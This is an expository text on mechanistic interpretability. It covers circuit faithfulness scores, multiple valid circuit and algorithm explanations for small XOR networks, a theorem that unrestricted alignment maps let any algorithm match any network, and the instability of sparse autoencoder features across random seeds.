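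They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, which had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" and not "is" after "The parents". To score a circuit, they set every node outside it to its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. They call the remaining share the circuit's faithfulness, and the share that remains after averaging out the circuit itself its completeness. Suppose the full model prefers the correct verb by 4 points, and has no preference when every node is at its average. If the circuit alone gives a preference of 3.8, its faithfulness is 0.95. If the preference is 0.2 without the circuit, its completeness is 0.05. (Unlike the completeness score for attribution graphs, this one is best at 0.)

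With an improved method for estimating each neuron's importance, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores, so neurons were about as sparse as SAE units. This total counts a neuron separately at each token, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller. Using neurons also removes the need for error nodes, because neurons are parts of the model rather than an approximation of it.

This answers the claim that circuits made of neurons must be unmanageably large, but it does not show that each neuron has a single meaning. In the rotated AND network, a circuit with both hidden units is trivially faithful and complete, but the label "the first input is 1" still misdescribes h₁'s role. The 200 neurons might also take part in many other tasks, where a label such as "plural subject" would not fit them. The agreement tests use only sentences from four simple templates, so they cannot rule this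 out.

Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment with neurons. They report that small sets of neurons encode steps such as going from a city to its state, and that steering these sets changes the answer. Each label applies to a set of neurons on a particular task. That may be why this approach did better than Huang and colleagues' audit, which tested whether a single neuron could represent a concept by itself.

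### Decomposing the weights

A different reply is to look for parts in the weights, which determine what the network does with any activation pattern. Researchers would split a weight matrix W into simple components that add up to the original:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In this simplest form, each component measures how far the incoming pattern points along its v and writes that amount along its u. A good decomposition would use simple components and need only a few of them for any one input. The features would then be the directions the components read from and write to.

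This would help with the animals, because one component could respond to the elephant direction and another to the size direction, without anyone having to write the activation pattern as a sum of both. The method would also ignore a curve in the data if no component responded to it. Such methods are hard to scale because a model has far more weights than activations, and researchers have only begun to develop them.

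Even a perfect decomposition of a network's weights would not determine the labels for its components. Two networks could have identical weights and receive the same numbers as input, even though the numbers encode pictures of cats and dogs for one network and two kinds of medical scan for the other. Their components would be identical, so whether "cat" or a diagnosis was the right label would depend only on where the inputs came from.

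## Can incompatible labels pass the same tests?

Knowing what a network's inputs and outputs stand for does not determine how to label the features in between. XOR, for example, returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then return 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Or it could compute whether only the left input is 1 and whether only the right input is 1, then return 1 if either is true. Both algorithms are correct on every input, so behaviour alone cannot show which one a network uses. Researchers look inside the network to find out, and they usually expect their tests to rule out all but one explanation.

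### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues tested this expectation on networks small enough that a computer could check every candidate. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output, and it computes XOR perfectly.

They searched in two ways. One search began with circuits. They ran every possible circuit with all other units and connections removed, and kept those that still computed XOR without error. They then tried to label each unit in these circuits with a logic gate such as AND or OR. They accepted a gate if a boundary on the unit's activation separated the cases where the gate gives 1 from those where it gives 0.

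In the other search, the researchers started with two algorithms for XOR, looked for groups of units that could hold the intermediate variables, and tested each placement with interchange interventions.

| Candidates | Test | Number that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Computes XOR alone, without error | 85 |
| Labellings of those circuits | Every unit's activation fits its gate | 45,543 (about 536 per circuit) |
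| Placements of two chosen algorithms | Interchange accuracy of 100% | 159, with some for each algorithm |

The totals would be higher if the search had been wider. The labelling search considered only one unit per gate, and the two algorithms were chosen from 56 formulas for XOR that would fit a network of this depth. Trivial renaming did not inflate the totals. Swapping 0 and 1 turns an electronic AND gate into an OR gate, but higher activation always counted as 1, so the search excluded that swap.

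Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the one that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement of an algorithm. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, though only up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected a reduction because a network that computes more gates has less spare capacity.

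They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Its early layers had 128 units, too many to search, so they searched only the last layers, which had three, and found 3,209 working circuits. Any of these could complete a working circuit in the earlier layers, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. The problem therefore also occurs with more complicated data, but the result is weaker evidence about larger networks, because the part they searched was hardly bigger than the XOR network.

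### Twenty-four readings of one circuit

The number of explanations does not measure how much they disagree. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 labellings of a single circuit in another XOR network, so we can compare them. The comparison below is not in their paper, but it uses only their list.

The circuit has two units in its first hidden layer, which we can call p and q. The boundaries in the list imply that both of them respond to how many inputs are 1:

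| Inputs equal to 1 | Activation of p | Activation of q |
|---|---|---|
| none | above 0.321 | above 0.693 |
| one | between −0.003 and 0.321 | between 0.230 and 0.693 |
| both | below −0.003 | below 0.230 |

High activation of p means "the inputs are not both 1" if we put the boundary at −0.003, and "neither input is 1" if we put it at 0.321. These two labels give opposite values whenever exactly one input is 1. In twelve of the labellings, p means "not both" and q means "neither", and in the other twelve the meanings are swapped.

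This conflict arises because the method allows each label only two values. The label "how many inputs are 1" has three values and fits both units, and either of the two-valued labels follows from it. It is true that p is above −0.003 when the inputs are not both 1, but it is doubtful that this boundary matters to the next layer. An interchange intervention could test whether it does by running the network with exactly one input set to 1, while giving p the activation it has when neither input is 1. The label "not both" is true either way, so if it describes p's role, the output should not change.

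Other disagreements concern combinations that never occur. Some of the labellings place the same boundary on a unit in the second hidden layer, but the unit is "p OR q" in one and a copy of p in another. The two gates differ only when p is 0 and q is 1. Where p means "not both" and q means "neither", that would require both inputs to be 1 and neither to be 1. The pattern (1, 1) in the equality network is contradictory in the same way.

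If we group the 24 labellings by their boundaries, we get six label maps. Each map has four sets of gates, which agree on every input and differ only on combinations that no input produces. In some maps, one unit in the second layer always has the correct answer and the other always has its opposite. We cannot tell from ordinary inputs whether the output copies the first unit or negates the second, but we might be able to tell by changing just one of them.

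The labelling search was lenient because it relied on ordinary inputs. When Méloux and colleagues started from algorithms on the same network and required perfect interchange accuracy, only four of the 56 formulas passed. The two searches use different descriptions of algorithms, so their totals aren't directly comparable. Still, interventions appear to eliminate many explanations but leave more than one.

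### Which disagreements matter?

Claims about 85 different working circuits can all be true. If a network has two routes to the same answer, and either is enough, "this circuit can compute XOR" is true of both. Two researchers contradict each other only if each claims to have found *the* circuit. Méloux and colleagues collect examples of papers that use the definite article this way without having shown that there is only one circuit.

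Two labels conflict if they predict different results for the same intervention. Labels that differ only in how detailed they are, such as "how many inputs are 1" and "neither input is 1", are compatible.

Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic view that an explanation only has to be useful for prediction or control, so having several is no problem. They compare the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations assume different underlying quantities but predict the same results. It seems reasonable to treat labellings as equivalent in this way if they agree about every permitted experiment. But an experiment could separate "not both" and "neither" as claims about p's role, so they are rival hypotheses until someone runs it.

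Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. Sparsity failed to single out one explanation in these experiments, and it would be odd to reject a completely different account because it needs one more unit. A more promising suggestion is to require researchers to show both that a circuit reproduces the behaviour and that the parts it excludes make no difference to that behaviour. This would rule out circuits that work in isolation but play little part in the intact network.

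### Matching any algorithm to any network

Interventions can rule out explanations only if researchers limit how they match the network to the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues matched the algorithm's variables with groups of neurons. Distributed alignment search also allows researchers to rotate the activation space first. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if researchers may use any invertible change of coordinates, however complicated. They call such a change an alignment map.

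They proved that with no limit on the alignment map, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task, with an interchange accuracy of 100%. The proof makes five assumptions:

- One could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts, because each is a finite string of tokens.
- Different inputs produce different activation patterns in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
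- In every layer, each possible output has at least one activation pattern that leads to it, even if no input produces that pattern.
- The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable can have a unit of its own, in the right order, with at least one unit left over in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

None of these assumptions concerns how the network arrives at its answers. Sutter and colleagues argue that the assumptions are reasonable in practice, although a ReLU layer can lose information about its input. They prove that transformers with random weights almost surely don't lose this information if activations have unlimited precision.

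To illustrate the idea of the proof, suppose a network reports whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are equal. One algorithm, "copy", stores the left input in a variable and then compares it with the right input. Another, "compare", has a variable for whether the inputs are equal and outputs its value.

The alignment map gives each activation pattern two new coordinates, one for the algorithm's variable and one extra. Both coordinates can identify the entire input. For example, the patterns for 00, 01, 10 and 11 can become (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). A label map can then recover any property of the input from the variable's coordinate, including "the left input is 0" and "the inputs are equal".

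An interchange intervention replaces the variable's coordinate with its value from another input. Running the network on 00 with the coordinate from 01 gives the pair (2, 1), which no input produces. The alignment map must turn this pair back into an activation pattern. It can map the pair to any pattern not already assigned to another pair, so it maps it to one that leads to whatever output the algorithm predicts.

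| Base input | Source input | New coordinates | "Copy" predicts | "Compare" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 01 | (2, 1) | equal | unequal |
| 00 | 10 | (3, 1) | unequal | unequal |
| 00 | 11 | (4, 1) | unequal | equal |

The map for "copy" sends (2, 1) to a pattern that makes the network answer "equal", and the map for "compare" sends it to one that makes the network answer "unequal". Both maps are invertible and give perfect accuracy. The full proof repeats this layer by layer. There are always enough unused patterns, because there are more lists of real numbers than there are inputs. The network's answers always match the algorithm's predictions, because whoever builds the map has already put those predictions into it.

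All of this freedom comes from unreached patterns, but requiring altered activations to stay close to natural ones, as Grant and colleagues' training penalty encourages, would not remove it. A sufficiently small change to an activation pattern leaves the network's answer unchanged, so infinitely many unreached patterns around the one for 00 also lead to "equal", and infinitely many around the one for 01 lead to "unequal". The map can use these patterns, which can be arbitrarily close to natural ones.

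Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's and Searle's triviality arguments, because causal requirements like Chalmers's are not enough to block it.

### Explaining networks that cannot do the task

The theorem guarantees that a suitable alignment map exists, but not that it can be found. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps from examples. They compared three kinds of map: matching with individual neurons, rotations, and reversible neural networks, which can represent complicated changes of coordinates.

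The first experiment used the same-or-different task on two pairs of objects and a small trained network with 16 units per layer. When the map was a rotation, the algorithm that compares each pair separately matched the early layers well, but its accuracy fell substantially in the third layer. Someone who used only rotations might conclude that the comparisons are no longer available there as separate variables. When the map was a reversible network, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so that conclusion depended on the choice of map.

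When the method was applied to a network with random weights, the most complex maps achieved an accuracy of more than 80%, where guessing would give about 50%. Yet an untrained network cannot do this task, so there is no success for the label "compares each pair, then compares the results" to explain.

Another algorithm copies the first object into a variable and computes the answer from there in a single step. It scored about 50% with every kind of map. This looks like a case where even a powerful map can refute a wrong hypothesis, but Sutter and colleagues don't interpret it that way. Further experiments suggested that the hidden layers do encode the first object, and that their reversible network was too limited to make use of it. The failure may therefore say more about the search than about the network. (The theorem does not strictly apply to this task, because its objects are lists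 of continuously varying numbers.)

In one task, a language model must work out who receives a drink, Mary or John. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second, and it outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues looked for this variable in the middle layer of Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but with a reversible network as the map, the algorithm matched the untrained versions of all the models with 100% accuracy. For the two smallest models, the match was slightly less accurate after training, possibly because training had squeezed their activations into fewer directions.

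A model that cannot do the task can pass the test because every tested case goes through the alignment map. The map receives activations that encode the whole sentence, and it is trained to make the model output the right name. It can therefore compute the answer itself and produce activations that make the model output it. These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

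Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on the largest model at several points in its training, and the results depended on how flexible the map was. A reversible network with eight layers was almost perfect at every point, including before training started. Reversible networks with one or two layers became perfect only as training progressed. A rotation came close only at the end, and its accuracy roughly tracked the model's, which began to improve around step 3,000. So we can learn almost nothing about the model from the accuracy of a very flexible map, but we may learn a good deal from the simplest map that works.

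### Can a limit on the maps solve the problem?

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. The test can then fail, as it did when Geiger, Wu and colleagues looked for a variable recording which object comes first. But the result now depends on the network encoding its variables linearly, and the onion codes in small recurrent networks show that this does not always happen. Researchers who allow only linear maps may therefore miss variables that the network uses, but without that limit they will find whatever they look for. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

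Researchers had a similar debate earlier about probes. A complex probe can find almost any property in a network's activations, perhaps because it has learned the task itself. They proposed, among other things, measuring how much a probe can memorise and weighing its accuracy against its complexity, but they never agreed on a solution. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to trust the linear map in their language-model experiment because its score followed the model's performance, but they admit they can't justify this formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task.

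Even without a general theory, researchers can use an untrained network as a control, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues did for rotations. A rotation that works only after training is some evidence about what the network learned, but a rival algorithm might also fit under the same kind of map. Limiting the maps keeps the test from being trivial, but more than one explanation can still pass. Méloux and colleagues used nothing more flexible than groups of neurons and still found 159 placements.

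Another reply is that a good map should work on inputs that were not used to find it. The theorem does not guarantee this. It constructs the map using complete knowledge of the network, the algorithm and every input, which Sutter and colleagues describe as an extreme form of overfitting. When they trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low.

Yet ordinary held-out data would not have exposed the problem, because the perfect scores on untrained language models already came from test sentences that the maps had not been trained on. A test of generalisation has to change something that a map could have memorised, such as the names, and researchers have to guess what that might be.

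### Implementing an algorithm without being explained by it

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's consequence. They think a network implements every algorithm that some alignment map can match with it, because an experimenter can use the map to produce each result the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every such algorithm explains the network.

They illustrate the difference with a system for the same-or-different task. One intermediate variable, D₁, records whether the first pair is equal, and another, D₂, already contains the final answer. The output copies D₂, so changing D₁ alone has no effect on it. The same system can also be described with two new variables, B₁ = D₁ and B₂ = "D₁ and D₂ agree". B₂ is 1 exactly when the second pair is equal. In these terms, the system matches the algorithm that compares each pair separately and then compares the results.

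When both pairs are equal, for example, D₁, D₂, B₁ and B₂ are all 1. Under the algorithm, setting B₁ to 0 and leaving B₂ at 1 should change the answer to "different relations". To keep B₂ at 1, the experimenter has to set D₂ to 0 along with D₁. The answer changes as predicted, but only because D₂ changed. The label "the first pair is equal" correctly describes what D₁ indicates, and it can seem to describe a cause of the answer because the new variables tie every change in D₁ to a change in D₂.

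Many people would say that this system does not really use the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is about explanation. If we cared only about one network's behaviour on a fixed list of inputs, a causal description that gave us complete control would probably be enough. But we usually want to know how the network will respond to inputs nobody has tried, or how further training will change it. A map designed around known inputs gives us no reason to expect it to work in those cases. An algorithm is more likely to predict new behaviour if its variables correspond to parts the network uses to deal with new cases.

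They cite one piece of evidence for this, a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues on tasks such as deciding whether a price lies between two numbers. Variables found with linear maps helped predict how well a model would do on variants of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira, including some variants where other prediction methods could fail. This suggests that linear maps often find something the model relies on, but it does not show that non-linear maps never do. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to differ between kinds of system.

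They also find it somewhat reassuring that the maps in the theorem are hard to find, saying that even reversible networks with many layers could not learn them. But the search failed only for the algorithm that copies the first object. For the other algorithms, it succeeded even on untrained networks, so the difficulty of finding maps does little to prevent incompatible labels from passing the same tests.

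Researchers can't always test labels on new inputs. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a researcher who has tried them all still has to intervene on the network to choose between "not both" and "neither" for the unit p.

### Do repeated runs find the same features?

Researchers who label SAE units face a related problem when they train the SAE, even though they don't choose an alignment map. Training starts from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. If the units were the network's own features, two runs that differed only in the seed should find the same units.

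Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that differ only in their random seed often learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 units on a feed-forward block of the language model Llama 3 8B, and only about 30% of the features were shared between seeds. The overlap was greater for standard SAEs than for TopK SAEs.

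Feature absorption suggests one way incompatible labels could pass the same tests. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" by a direction s, and adds a direction t₁ for "short" or t₂ for "small". All three directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. An SAE has only two units for these words. Since most words that begin with "s" have just the direction s, one unit learns that direction. The other can learn the combined direction for "short", (s + t₁)/√2, or the one for "small", (s + t₂)/√2. If the two words are equally common, both solutions have the same reconstruction error and sparsity penalty, so which one the SAE learns can depend on its random starting weights.

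| | Unit for s is active on | Other unit is active on |
|---|---|---|
| Run A | S-words except "short" | "short" |
| Run B | S-words except "small" | "small" |

The labels in this table do not contradict each other, because they describe different units in different SAEs. Each label can have perfect precision and recall. They conflict only if someone treats both lists as inventories of what the network represents. One inventory makes "short" a special case and "small" an ordinary S-word, and the other does the reverse, but the network in this example treats the two words alike.

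Comparing several seeds would reveal that these units are unstable. But units that recur across seeds are not necessarily features of the network. If the SAE had a third unit, training would favour separate units for "short" and "small", and the "starts with S" unit would be inactive on both. Every run could then produce the same three units with the same three labels, even though the network has one direction that all S-words share.
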